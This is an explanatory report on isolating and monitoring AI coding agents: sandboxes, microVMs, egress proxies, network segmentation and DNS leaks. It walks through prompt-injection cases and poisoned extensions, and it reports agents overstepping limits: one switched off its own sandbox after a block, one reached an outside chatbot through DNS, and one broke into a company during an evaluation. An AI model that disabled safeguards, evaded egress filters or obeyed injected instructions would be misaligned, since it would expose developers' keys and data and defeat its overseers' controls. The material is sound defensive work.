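# Network segmentation and behavioural monitoring for AI development environments

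## Why does a coding agent need a network boundary of its own?

A coding agent is a large language model that does programming work with tools for reading and editing files, running commands and using the network. Network segmentation divides a computer network into parts and filters the traffic between them. Behavioural monitoring records what programs and users do and searches the records for signs of trouble. Companies have long used both to protect offices and data centres from intruders. Coding agents complicate this protection because an agent often runs on a trusted developer's machine, under that developer's name, but does things the developer neither typed nor foresaw.

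### One ordinary job

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into a team's shared code. The request goes first to the harness, the program around the model that carries out its actions, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The model replies with a tool call, a request for one action, which here is to run the test. The harness runs it and adds the output to the text the model works from. Further calls open a source file, install a missing package from a public registry, change a few lines, run the test again and push the result to the code host. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle in general form and adopts programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

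| Step | What the step needs | What the developer's account also opens |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test | The project folder | Other projects, files of stored passwords, SSH keys (which log in to other machines) |
| Install a package | One package registry | Any internet address, since a package's install script can open connections of its own |
| Open a pull request | The code host and a key to one repository | The developer's other repositories, cloud accounts, build and deployment systems |

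A coding agent needs very little access to do its job, but the developer's account it runs under can reach far more. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software*, a consultancy's commentary, lists source code, logged-in sessions and cloud credentials among the contents of a developer's workstation, and adds that some developers can also connect to production systems with sensitive data. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a test by the security firm Forever Security in which a single malicious file, opened in a coding tool's built-in browser, collected SSH keys, password files and package-registry tokens from the researchers' own machine.

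A separate network boundary mattered less when AI tools only suggested text. A completion tool proposes a line, and nothing happens until the developer accepts it and later runs the program. SC Media's *How coding agents are changing application risk* describes the shift from these tools to agents that execute commands and alter repositories. In its example of a bug fix, an agent consults the repository, public documentation and a GitHub issue before it edits anything. The agent now reads and acts in the same loop, often with no person in between.

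The laptop is the most familiar place to run an agent, but agents also work in cloud workspaces (remote machines that a developer reaches through an editor or browser), on build runners (servers that compile and test each proposed change, and may hold the keys for publishing software), and in the environments where AI laboratories train and test new models. The keys within an agent's reach and the neighbouring machines differ from place to place.

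### Segments and filters in a small office

If an office's ten laptops, web server, payroll server and payroll database all share one undivided network, any laptop can open a connection to the database. Someone who takes over the receptionist's laptop through a malicious email attachment can try the payroll server next, then the database, then the backups. Going from one compromised machine or service to others in the same network is called lateral movement.

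Segmentation puts the laptops in one part of the network and the servers in another, with a filter between them. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, treats each segment as a separate network, with an enforcement point at its edge where the organisation can isolate, check and monitor traffic. Microsegmentation divides the network into smaller segments. In CISA's example, a traditional data centre keeps all its servers in one segment, so any compromised laptop could reach all of them. A microsegmented data centre lets each server connect only to the servers it needs for its function. The office's payroll database, for example, would accept connections only from the payroll server.

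A filter can block a list of forbidden connections or, more strictly, refuse everything except the destinations on an allowlist. The stricter approach is called default deny. It can apply to incoming traffic and to egress, the traffic that leaves a machine or segment. Filtering egress matters as much as filtering incoming traffic, since stolen data has to leave by some route.

In the office example, the intruder's connections look out of place. CISA recommends checking more than network addresses, and its guidance describes a user who gets one level of access from a known device during business hours and another from an unknown device abroad at night. A coding agent on a developer's laptop passes all of these checks because it works from the developer's account and device, with a valid key, during business hours. The agent is an untrusted program inside a trusted user's session, so a filter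 that sorts traffic by user and machine cannot tell the agent's requests from the developer's. The agent needs its own machine (real or virtual), account and keys before a network rule can treat it differently from the developer.

Pirch and colleagues reach a similar position by comparing agents to operating systems. They treat the model as an untrusted user and the harness as the kernel, the core of an operating system that checks what users' programs ask for. The analogy failed in the same way for all four agents they examined, because the code that enforced file-access rules ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. They studied general-purpose personal assistants and excluded coding agents on the ground that vendors control those agents' execution environments more tightly. That reasoning is fair for a hosted product but less convincing for an agent that somebody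 starts on a laptop with full rights.

### Three sources of harm

Prompt injection is text placed in material that an agent reads to make it follow an outsider's instructions. It works because the model receives everything as one stream of text and does not reliably separate the developer's request from a sentence in a web page. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Forever Security found, on a customer's computer, an instruction file of the kind that coding agents read when they start work in a folder. The file directed Codex to install a malicious package, and Codex did so in more than 90% of the firm's attempts to reproduce the attack. Claude Code was more resistant, but about half the time a different file made it send its traffic, including its login token, to a server that the researchers controlled.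 These figures come from a security vendor's own tests, and its researchers wrote the file used against Claude Code, modelling it on the attacker's, so the results are weak evidence of how often such attacks work in the wild. They do show how much a network boundary's protection depends on its egress rules. An allowlist would have blocked traffic to the unknown server but not the package download, because the package was on npm, the public registry that most JavaScript projects have to reach.

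A malicious package or tool can do damage through its own code, without influencing the model. On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension, which Anthropic had not developed, was available for about 11 hours in the extension marketplace of the code editor Cursor. Cursor put the number of affected users at up to 5,000, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the code ran as soon as the editor loaded it, planted a login key for the attacker and opened an outbound tunnel to the attacker's server. It also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 stored settings that looked like passwords or cloud keys. A boundary around only the agent's commands would have missed all this, because the extension ran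 in the editor.

In May 2026, an attacker who compromised one GitHub employee's machine stole about 3,800 internal repositories, a figure confirmed in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026). A poisoned version of another editor extension, Nx Console, was available for roughly 18 minutes, and the employee's editor updated itself in that window. According to SANS ISC, which tracks security incidents, the attacker then stole the developer's secrets and moved laterally through GitHub's internal build systems. The attack did not require an agent to misbehave, but agents install packages and load plugins all day with the same privileges. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that four major coding agents fetched plugins by the identifier of a reviewed version and never verified that the code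 they received matched it.

An agent can also exceed its instructions with no attacker involved. If a developer asks for a passing test and something blocks the obvious route, the agent may find another that nobody authorised, because it loops until the task succeeds and treats a refusal as another error to work around. Forever's tests of Cursor include a case that began with an attacker but went beyond the attacker's instructions. A web page carried a hidden command, the agent proposed it, the developer approved it with one keypress, and Cursor's sandbox (an execution environment that limits which files, destinations and system functions a program can use) blocked it. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although, as Help Net Security notes, nothing in the page had told it to do so. Cursor has since patched the flaw. No outside attacker was involved in the July 2026 break-in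 at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents carried out during a security evaluation.

These three problems have different remedies, and a developer will often not know which one caused an odd request. A network filter applies the same rule whatever the cause, which is a strong reason to place it outside the model and outside anything the agent can reconfigure.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

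An outsider can steal data through an agent only when three conditions hold at once. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists them as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Without private data, there is nothing worth stealing. Without untrusted content, an outsider cannot give the agent instructions. Without external communication, the agent may still follow the instructions and collect secrets, but it cannot send them out.

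A coding agent on a laptop has access to private data from the start, including the repository and keys. It also reads text that a stranger may have written, such as READMEs, issue comments and error messages from third-party packages, and it can send data out through web requests, package downloads and pushed branches. In 2025, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack that combined all three in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. According to Willison's summary, a poisoned integration guide on the web led the tool to gather credentials and code from the workspace and send them out by browsing to a malicious site.

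Willison is sceptical of products that claim to detect and stop 95% of such attacks, and an attacker may get past a detector with that success rate by trying repeatedly. If each malicious issue comment independently has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and an attacker can post 20 in an afternoon. Willison also observes that vendors who fixed flaws of this kind usually did so by blocking the route through which data could leave. Agentic Software Engineering's *Sandboxing*, a practitioners' guide, concludes that an agent's built-in permission settings are not enough while all three conditions hold, and recommends an isolated environment with restricted files and controlled network access.

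Willison advises users to avoid the combination altogether. A coding agent can hardly do so and still be useful, because it must read both private code and other people's text. A team can still shrink each element, such as by giving the agent access to one repository instead of the whole disk and a short list of destinations instead of the whole internet. Some risk remains. Willison cites an attack on GitHub's official connector for AI agents in which a public issue contained the malicious instructions, a private repository contained the data, and a pull request carried the data out. All three elements were at a single address that any sensible allowlist would include. The scheme also covers only theft, and an agent can delete files or write a weakness into the code without an outward channel.

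### Two systems without inner walls

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports what an IBM Research team found when it attacked, with permission, two proprietary agent products in 2025.

The first product was an assistant that diagnoses bugs reported on GitHub and proposes repairs. It worked on a copy of the repository and could browse files and run shell commands from an approved list. An outsider who could only open an issue could plant instructions in it, formatted so that a human reviewer would not see them on the page. Once the repository's owner tagged the issue for the assistant, it carried out those instructions. The approved list also failed to restrict what the assistant could run, because several of the commands have lesser-known features that start other programs. The testers then opened a connection from the assistant's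 container (a lightweight isolated environment) to an outside server, which gave them a command line within the company's cloud. The container could still reach internal storage that held copies of other subscribed repositories.

The second product let users build chatbots with custom tools, so it ran users' Python code by design. Its container did not restrict outbound connections and held certificates and the addresses of internal services. Data from one session also persisted into later ones, where another user might find it. When asked for code to connect to an outside server, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but still wrote and ran it.

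One development team explained the holes by saying that a user who tags an issue consents to whatever the agent then does. The team had also relied on its existing production cloud, which had hosted ordinary applications safely and came with logging and anomaly detection. Like the office filter, the anomaly detection missed the agent's actions because they came from a trusted internal service and not from an outside address.

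Eykholt and colleagues recommend four controls: sandboxing, in which they include limiting outbound traffic to explicitly authorised endpoints; access rules that depend on the task and the data as well as the user's role; checks on the agent's inputs and outputs; and logging and monitoring. The testers had the source code of the first product, though they say this only saved time. The paper is good evidence of what an attacker can reach when internal controls are missing. But it covers only two products, so it doesn't show how many others lack these controls, and it reports no second round of attacks with the four controls in place, so it doesn't show how well they would work.

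### Limiting and recording

Segmentation limits what can happen, while monitoring shows what has happened or, at best, what is happening now. The IBM team found that logging was weak too. The products did not always log the agent's internal steps, so conventional logs showed a command without the instruction that had led to it. CISA advises organisations designing a segment to work out how an adversary could get around it and to monitor any such route that they cannot close.

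The tampered Claude Code extension shows why filtering and monitoring are both needed. It tried to reach its operator's server about once a minute. A default-deny filter would block every attempt, but the malware would still be on the machine, free to use any destination on the allowlist, and without monitoring nobody would know. With monitoring but no filter, an analyst might well notice the connection, but only some hours after the tunnel had opened.

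## Where can an agent run, and what separates it from everything else?

A coding agent can run as an ordinary process on a laptop, in a container, in a microVM (a small virtual machine with its own kernel), in a remote workspace on its own network segment, or on a build runner. Different software enforces the separation in each place, and the agent always shares something with its surroundings.

| Placement | What enforces the separation | What the agent still shares |
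|---|---|---|
| Process on the laptop | User accounts and operating-system rules for files and connections | The kernel, and every file the rules leave readable |
| Container | Namespaces, which the kernel maintains | The kernel, and any folder mounted from the host machine |
| MicroVM | A hypervisor | The hardware, mounted folders and forwarded ports |
| Remote workspace in its own subnet | A hypervisor, and a firewall at the edge of the subnet | The services behind the firewall's permitted routes |
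| Build runner | A container or virtual machine, and a firewall or Kubernetes NetworkPolicy | Build caches, publishing keys and often the kernel |

### From the laptop to the build runner

Operating systems isolate users from each other far better than they isolate programs run by the same user. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that when he joined OpenAI's Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command or let Codex run every command without restriction. OpenAI later ran the agent's commands under separate Windows accounts, including CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline (InfoQ, 2026), so that firewall rules can control their network access. OpenAI also keeps a fallback mode that runs commands under the developer's own account with reduced rights, so firewall rules have no separate account to match.

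Agents can run in the built-in Seatbelt sandbox on macOS or in bubblewrap on Linux. Both limit the files and connections available to a process and to everything it starts, but the process still shares a kernel with the developer's other programs. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, warns that code inside such a sandbox can exploit a flaw in the shared kernel and take over the whole machine.

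A container has the same weakness. It relies on namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own view of the file system, the process list and the network. VirtusLab, a software consultancy, describes a Docker-based setup called Agent Sandbox, in which the container holds the project folder and some storage for the agent's settings, while the developer's home directory stays outside. Outgoing traffic must pass through a proxy, which by default permits only the model provider's address. A careless configuration can undo these protections. If the developer mounts Docker's control socket so that the agent can build its own containers, the agent can start a new container with any host folder inside it.

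A microVM runs under a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer's hardware among several virtual machines. Code that takes over the kernel inside the microVM must still break through the hypervisor to reach the host. NVIDIA recommends this stronger separation and considers its overhead modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for the model. gVisor is a middle option that places a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the agent and the host's kernel. NVIDIA prefers it to fully sharing the host's kernel but says its guarantees may be weaker than a virtual machine's.

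In a remote workspace, the agent runs on a different computer from the one where the developer keeps keys and other projects. NVIDIA's *Always-on, Autonomous Agents, Now Safe for the AI Factory* places the agent in a single-user virtual machine and uses the developer's editor or terminal as a display. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a first phase that adds company sign-on, default-deny egress, central logging and human approval for actions that change anything. NVIDIA's *Reference Architecture* puts the agent, its tools and the programs they run in the same virtual machine and leaves separating them to a future variant. A hijacked agent may therefore be able to tamper with its own tools, and NVIDIA's second phase adds a sandbox within the workspace.

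Build runners are often containers on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines on which the Kubernetes software starts and stops containers. A NetworkPolicy is a Kubernetes rule that lists which connections a chosen set of containers may open or accept. It has no effect unless the cluster's network software supports it. It matches labels and numeric addresses, not website names, so a team that needs rules by name has to add a proxy. VirtusLab's *Network isolation* warns that production often shares address ranges with staging, the rehearsal copy of production, so a rule that admits one may admit both. VirtusLab otherwise accepts any mechanism, provided that the infrastructure enforces the boundary. Removing the network route to production keeps an agent out even if it ignores an instruction to stay away.

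### Why an editor assistant is hard to isolate

An assistant in an editor is spread over several programs. Extensions run as part of the editor. Hooks are commands that run automatically on certain events, such as when the developer submits a prompt. Tool servers are separate programs that give the agent more abilities, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a start-up script often launches them. All of these normally have the editor's permissions, which are the same as the developer's.

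A sandbox around the agent's shell commands covers only part of the assistant. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands and the processes they start. The tools that read and edit files and fetch web pages run in the Claude Code process itself, under its permission rules. MCP servers and hooks run on the host without constraint. Anthropic therefore considers this sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work.

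The alternative is to put the entire agent process inside the boundary. Anthropic offers a separate package, still a beta research preview, that runs Claude Code, its hooks and its tool servers under the same operating-system restrictions. Pirch and colleagues found the same approach among general-purpose assistants, where some projects run an existing agent unchanged inside a secure runtime because security is difficult to retrofit. But such a wrapper does not cover the editor, which is where the tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor ran.

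Developers can also move much of the editor into a dev container. The editor's window stays on the laptop, while its working parts, including many extensions, run in the container next to the code. The two halves need a permanent link, which weakens the separation between container and laptop. According to VirtusLab, researchers have shown that an extension inside a VS Code dev container can use this link to run commands on the developer's machine without breaking the container's isolation. VS Code also forwards access to the developer's authentication agent, so a process in the container can use the unlocked keys on the host to sign requests. VirtusLab suspects that JetBrains editors have similar weaknesses but knows of no comparable public research on them.

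An agent confined to the project folder can also write a build script, a Git hook (a command that Git runs automatically, for example at each commit) or an editor setting that the developer may later trigger outside the sandbox. Anthropic's wrapper blocks writes to several such files. On macOS it checks each write as it happens, but on Linux it lists the forbidden paths only at launch, so it does not cover repositories that the agent creates afterwards. Anthropic advises users to review whatever an unattended Linux session has created. VirtusLab's broader rule is to treat the agent's changes like a stranger's pull request and review them before running any of them outside the sandbox.

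### NVIDIA's list, and why it starts with the operating system

The NVIDIA Red Team regards three controls as mandatory and six more as recommended.

| Control | Status | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Block connections except to known-good destinations | Mandatory | Theft of data, and remote control of the machine |
| Block writes outside the project folder | Mandatory | Changes to files that run automatically later |
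| Block the agent's writes to its own configuration, wherever it is | Mandatory | New hooks or tool servers that start outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the project folder | Recommended | Searches for keys and other projects |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts, if possible as a separate user | Recommended | Escape through hooks, scripts and tool servers |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Attacks on the host's kernel |
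| Ask for approval every time an action would cross the boundary | Recommended | Reuse of an old approval by a later attack |
| Supply only the keys that the task needs, preferably through a credential broker | Recommended | Theft of everything in the developer's environment |
| Destroy or rebuild the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Build-up of code, keys and leftover tools |

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits because the harness can't monitor what a command does once it starts. Suppose the harness approves a command to run the project's tests, and the test program loads a library that opens a network connection. The harness has checked only the name of the test command. A rule in the operating system applies to the test program, the library and any further process they start. The IBM team's attack on the bug-fixing assistant succeeded by using approved commands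 to start unapproved programs.

NVIDIA calls for fresh approval each time, but it also warns that developers who see too many prompts stop reading them. To limit the prompts, it sorts actions into tiers. Company rules forbid access to the most sensitive files, and no developer can override them. The agent may read and write freely in its project folder, except for configuration files. Named exceptions cover routine needs, such as access to one particular key. All other actions require the developer's approval. If the exceptions do not fit the team's ordinary work, developers will still see too many prompts and click through them.

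The list is based on the experience of professional attackers. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which covers six later months of tests, reports that tight egress rules forced the testers to work through the agent itself, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. The testers still got some agents to reveal secrets through the chat window. Most of the agents were chat-connected assistants, and NVIDIA does not say how many it tested or how often each control worked, so the account is better evidence for the choice of controls than for their ranking.

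### Sandlock: confinement without administrator rights

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a sandbox for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute, any of which may contain a stranger's code. Starting a new container for each command would take too long, and many developers lack the administrator rights that stronger tools require. Sandlock confines each command with Linux features that an ordinary user can use.

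Programs affect the world outside their own memory through system calls, which are requests to the kernel to open a file, start a program or make a connection. In Sandlock, the kernel alone enforces rules that are fixed in advance, such as "write only in this folder". When a decision depends on what the command requests at that moment, a supervisor outside the sandbox makes it.

To run a command, Sandlock creates a new process and holds it before any of the command's code starts. The process first restricts itself through Landlock, a Linux feature that limits access to folders and network ports and contact with other processes. It then uses seccomp, another Linux feature, to install a filter that refuses some system calls and sends others to a supervisor. The command starts once the supervisor is attached.

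If the policy permits a named host, Sandlock looks up the host's IP address at the start and keeps it for the whole run, so a later change to the DNS record cannot redirect traffic. When the command tries to connect, the kernel pauses the request. The supervisor copies the destination address, checks the copy against the permitted addresses and, if it matches, uses the copy to connect. Without the copy, another thread of the same program could change the address between the check and the connection.

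The policy can also tighten during a run. Installing a package requires the network, but the tests that follow may not. The program that embeds Sandlock can withdraw network access when it detects the test runner starting. Wang and Zheng caution that hostile code can rename a program to avoid such a trigger, so the trigger should only add restrictions to a policy that is already safe.

Sandlock can connect several commands in a chain and give each its own limits. One stage might read private data without network access, while another can use the network but cannot open the private files. This applies Willison's advice to keep private data, untrusted text and external communication apart. Sandlock does not control what each stage passes on, so a hijacked early stage can still send misleading text to a later one. A developer who divides the task badly also gets no warning.

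Wang and Zheng measured the overhead on one Linux workstation. A trivial command took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock, including about 5 milliseconds of added startup time, and roughly 44 times as long in Docker. Running 50 such commands would therefore take 0.3 seconds in Sandlock and about 13 seconds if each ran in a new Docker container. Most of this advantage disappears if the agent keeps one container open for the whole job, as it does in a dev container.

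In a throughput test, the database program Redis handled 75,200 write requests a second with Sandlock and 75,500 without any sandbox, a difference within the normal variation between runs. With Docker, it reached about 76% of the unsandboxed rate. This test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, so it shows little about the delay from asking the supervisor. In a separate test, where two sandboxed programs exchanged small messages, that delay added about 35 microseconds to each round trip, raising it from 20 to 55. This is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for a model, but a test suite that makes a million such exchanges would take 35 seconds longer.

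There is less evidence on security. Sandlock enforced its policy in all ten checks, blocking, for example, a connection to an unlisted host and a read outside the permitted folders. The checks confirm that the rules work in ordinary cases, but nobody tried to break out. Sandlock also shares the host's kernel, and Wang and Zheng themselves recommend a microVM for running hostile programs from several customers on one machine. Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later and won't start on an older kernel, which is safer than running with weaker rules but excludes many existing machines.

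### SideKernel: a small virtual machine on a Mac

Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, began with a different problem, that many developers use no sandbox at all. He surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) currently ran them in a sandbox and 35 never had, most often because they had never considered it. The 33 current and former sandbox users complained most often about networking, repeated set-up and file sharing. He recruited through his own contacts and university forums, and a third of the agent users worked in security, so he expects the true rate of sandbox use to be lower.

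SideKernel runs Claude Code in a Linux microVM on macOS. A program on the Mac starts the virtual machine through Apple's virtualisation framework, and a small program inside the machine mounts the developer's current folder and handles network ports. Prasakis assumes that the agent is hostile and has full control within the sandbox, and draws two boundaries around it.

The south boundary separates the sandbox from the Mac. It protects the Mac's running programs and the files the developer has not shared. The agent can ask for another file, but the developer must approve the request outside the virtual machine. Claude's login stays on the Mac, where a small proxy adds it to outgoing requests. The north boundary separates the sandbox from every other machine. It keeps the shared files from leaking out and the agent from attacking others. A switch blocks all outbound traffic except requests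 to Anthropic's model service, and only the developer can approve turning it off.

Prasakis accepts some risks for convenience. The agent can read, change or destroy everything in the current folder. When a program in the sandbox opens a port, SideKernel automatically makes it available on the Mac, and a malicious agent could use this to present a harmful service to the developer. Network access is either fully on or fully off, so a developer who needs one package registry must give the sandbox access to the whole internet. That is a serious gap on the north boundary, because almost every real project installs packages.

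His evaluation has 23 tests, each checking whether a sandbox has a given capability. SideKernel passed 19, as did Docker Sandboxes, a free but closed-source product that also uses microVMs. Three other microVM tools passed 12 each. SideKernel passed eight of nine tests on file sharing and eight of nine on setting up the environment, but only three of five on networking, because it lacked an allowlist and a record of the sites contacted. Docker Sandboxes passed all five networking tests.

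These scores measure convenience more than protection. The test for pasting an image into the sandbox counts as much as the test for blocking traffic. Prasakis wrote the software, chose the tests and ran them, though he fixed the pass criteria beforehand. He gives no figures for start-up time or throughput, and SideKernel has had no formal security review. He argues that its architecture makes it secure, because an attacker must escape a virtual machine to reach the Mac. That argument is sound but incomplete, because the mounted folder and the automatic ports are designed to cross the virtual machine's boundary.

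### Four segments in one company

Both designs protect a single machine. A company must also decide what its agents can reach across the network. NVIDIA's *What Is Secure Agent Workspace?* describes an agent workspace separated from the user's device, the corporate network and the internet. VirtusLab's guide adds that agents should be able to reach development services but not production.

Suppose a company runs an online booking site and divides its network into four segments. Developer machines are the staff's laptops. Agent workspaces are virtual machines, one per task. The build services include the code host, a package proxy (an internal server that fetches and stores software packages), test runners, staging servers and a store of finished releases. Production holds the live site and its customer database. Firewalls block every connection the table does not permit.

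| Opens the connection | To developer machines | To agent workspaces | To build services | To production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer machines | No | Yes: developers start agents and follow their work | Yes: developers review and merge changes | No |
| Agent workspaces | No | No | Yes: agents fetch packages, push branches and request tests | No |
| Build services | No | No | Listed pairs only: test runners fetch code from the code host | No |
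| Production | No | No | Yes: live servers fetch approved releases | Listed pairs only: the booking site queries its database |

The table shows which side may open a connection. Replies travel back along the same connection, so an agent can show its output on a developer's screen without being able to open a connection to the laptop. Production likewise fetches its own releases, so the build server doesn't need access to it. Many companies instead let a build server log in to production, which gives anyone who controls that server a route to the live data. Traffic to the internet, including the agent's requests to its model, goes through a separate proxy with an allowlist.

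Suppose an attacker uses a poisoned web page to take over an agent that is repairing the booking form. The agent cannot open a connection to the customer database, to a laptop or to another agent's workspace. But it can still push a branch, and a test runner will execute the code in it. If the runner can also write to the release store, the attacker's code may reach production, because production fetches whatever the store holds. The company therefore needs to separate the build services from one another. Test runners may fetch code, but only a separate release server, which builds reviewed and merged changes, may write to the store.

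The same table limits accidents. VirtusLab gives the example of an agent that calls a live service by mistake while testing rewritten code, causing a real transaction. An agent in this company could work on code full of production addresses, and its test calls to them would fail. VirtusLab also says model evaluations should run inside the boundary. Teams tend to give test environments open internet access for realism, even though they deliberately push agents towards unusual behaviour during evaluations.

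### Separating agents from one another

Agents need to be isolated from each other because each may hold a different project's code and keys. If workspaces can connect freely, an attacker who takes over one agent can try all the others, and a mistake in one task can damage several. The firewall at the edge of the segment can't be relied on to block traffic between two workspaces, because that traffic may never pass through it. The hypervisor's network rules, or a NetworkPolicy if the workspaces are containers, must block that traffic.

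Shared writable storage can defeat this separation even when the agents have no connection to each other. If ten workspaces mount one folder of downloaded libraries to save time, a malicious package running in one workspace can alter a library in the folder. A second agent that later loads the library will run the attacker's code with its own project's keys. NVIDIA advises teams to avoid such mounts or scope them tightly, and never to mount anything writable where a program will later execute it. VirtusLab suggests read-only access to shared caches, which keeps most of the speed. A package proxy or another service that the agents cannot alter must then fill the cache. The repository is shared storage too, because a harmful hook in its configuration can affect everyone who clones it. Agents can also exchange messages through any service that accepts writes from both.

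A similar problem develops within a single workspace, which over weeks collects downloaded packages, generated scripts, cached logins and code from earlier projects. An attacker who takes it over after a month gets all of that, whereas a new environment would contain only the current task's files and keys. Any program the attacker plants also survives from one task to the next. NVIDIA therefore recommends creating a new environment for each task or even each command, or rebuilding the environment on a fixed schedule, such as weekly for virtual machines.

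Fresh environments take time to set up, so VirtusLab's guide recommends keeping containers ready with the current code and dependencies installed. A restart may not clear everything, however. SideKernel starts a new microVM each time, but its save command carries installed packages and changed settings into later sessions. If a developer saves after a malicious package has run, every later sandbox may start infected. A template is safer if it comes from a build that no agent has touched. Even then, deleting the environment doesn't reverse effects outside it, such as a pushed branch, a stolen key or an altered shared cache.

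## How are traffic, credentials and code changes controlled at the boundary?

An agent that couldn't send anything out of its sandbox would be safe but not very useful. Network requests, credentials and finished work all have to cross the boundary, and each needs different checks.

### Network requests: one download and one refusal

Network traffic usually leaves through an egress proxy, a program that makes outside connections on the agent's behalf and blocks destinations not on its allowlist. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the proxy used in Boundary-Bench, a framework they built to run coding agents under restrictions common in large companies. The framework's strictest setting permits 205 domains, a list adapted from the default for the web version of Claude Code, plus the address of the harness's vendor.

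When an agent under this policy installs a Python package, the installer, pip, requests a connection to the registry, pypi.org, through a proxy on the same machine, rather than looking up the registry's address itself. The firewall rule covers every program that runs under the agent's user account, and it allows traffic to the proxy. The proxy confirms that pypi.org is on the list, looks up its IP address, and checks that the address is not in a forbidden range. It then connects and passes data in both directions. A proxy that filters by domain does not decrypt this data, so the exchange between pip and the registry stays private. The registry's reply gives the location of the package file, which is on a second domain, files.pythonhosted.org, and the process repeats for that domain. If a team allowed only pypi.org, pip would find packages but fail to download them.

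Suppose the new package contains a script that reports to an unlisted server. The proxy returns HTTP status 403 ("forbidden"). If the script bypasses the proxy and tries to connect directly, the firewall rejects the attempt with a "connection refused" error. Neither message mentions a policy, which reveals little to a hostile program but means an honest agent has to guess whether the site is down. In one Boundary-Bench task, after the proxy refused the main archive for the R language, agents tried one mirror after another until they found the package in a permitted repository.

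### Why the agent must not control the proxy

A proxy alone restricts only the programs that use it. pip uses it because of a setting in its environment, which other programs can ignore. The firewall therefore blocks all outbound traffic from the agent's account except traffic to the proxy. If the proxy crashes, the agent loses network access instead of gaining an unfiltered connection.

This works only if the agent cannot change the firewall rule or the proxy. In Boundary-Bench, the proxy belongs to root (the administrator account), and the agent runs as an ordinary user who cannot become root. An agent with administrator rights on the same machine could delete the firewall rule or restart the proxy with a longer list. OpenAI's separate Windows accounts for Codex apply the same principle.

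*Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) sketches a similar design for one developer's laptop but puts the controls further from the agent. The agent normally runs in a virtual machine, or in a container when it needs the graphics processor, while the proxy and firewall run on the host. An agent that gained administrator rights inside the virtual machine would still be behind the host's firewall.

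| | Boundary-Bench | Winninger's design |
|---|---|---|
| Where the proxy runs | On the agent's machine, under the administrator account | On the host, in its own container |
| What the firewall rule matches | The agent's user account | The agent's user account, or the virtual machine's network interface |
| What the allowlist holds | 205 domains | PyPI, GitHub, Hugging Face, PyTorch, Arch Linux mirrors and a few model providers |
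| Private addresses | Refused for direct connections, and checked again after each name lookup | Refused for connections from the agent's account |

Winninger's rules also show how easily filters interfere with each other. One permanent rule drops the agent's traffic to all private addresses, including those of the developer's virtual private network. But the proxy has a private address, and on Linux a rejection in one set of firewall rules overrides an acceptance in another. So his start-up script has to add a narrow exception, which another script removes at the end.

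A rule must also survive a restart. NVD's *CVE-2026-12539 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that Docker Sandboxes applied its block on ICMP, the protocol behind the ping command, only when it first created a network. After Docker's background service restarted, a surviving sandbox could send ICMP traffic to any host.

There is no evidence yet on how well either design stops an attacker. Davidovich and colleagues use probes before each run to confirm that the restrictions are active, but they measure how much the restrictions hinder agents, not how well the restrictions protect against attacks. Winninger calls his system a prototype and suggests replacing its network layer with OpenShell, NVIDIA's more mature sandbox for agents.

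### Name lookups, cloud metadata and private addresses

An allowlist for web traffic does not automatically cover the DNS lookups that precede it. To find a site's address, a machine sends the site's name to a DNS server, which forwards the query until it reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. The owner receives whatever text the name contains, so a program with no web access can still leak data in the names it looks up and receive data in the answers.

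A firewall that lets the agent reach only the proxy will block ordinary DNS lookups, unless a DNS server the agent can reach forwards them. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, Docker Sandboxes had this gap. It applied its allowlist to web requests, but its built-in DNS server forwarded lookups for any name to the host. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot through DNS.

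It is safest for the proxy to do every DNS lookup. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) presents an open-source sandbox whose microVM has no network card, so the agent cannot make DNS queries and can only pass names to a proxy on the host. The proxy does not look up an unlisted name until someone has approved it, because the lookup alone would send the text of the name to the domain's owner.

Cloud metadata needs a separate rule because it is available inside the cloud machine's own network. Cloud providers run a service at a fixed address, usually 169.254.169.254, where a virtual machine can request information about itself, which may include temporary keys to the company's cloud account. The service usually responds to any program on the machine, so an agent in a cloud workspace could get those keys without breaking into anything.

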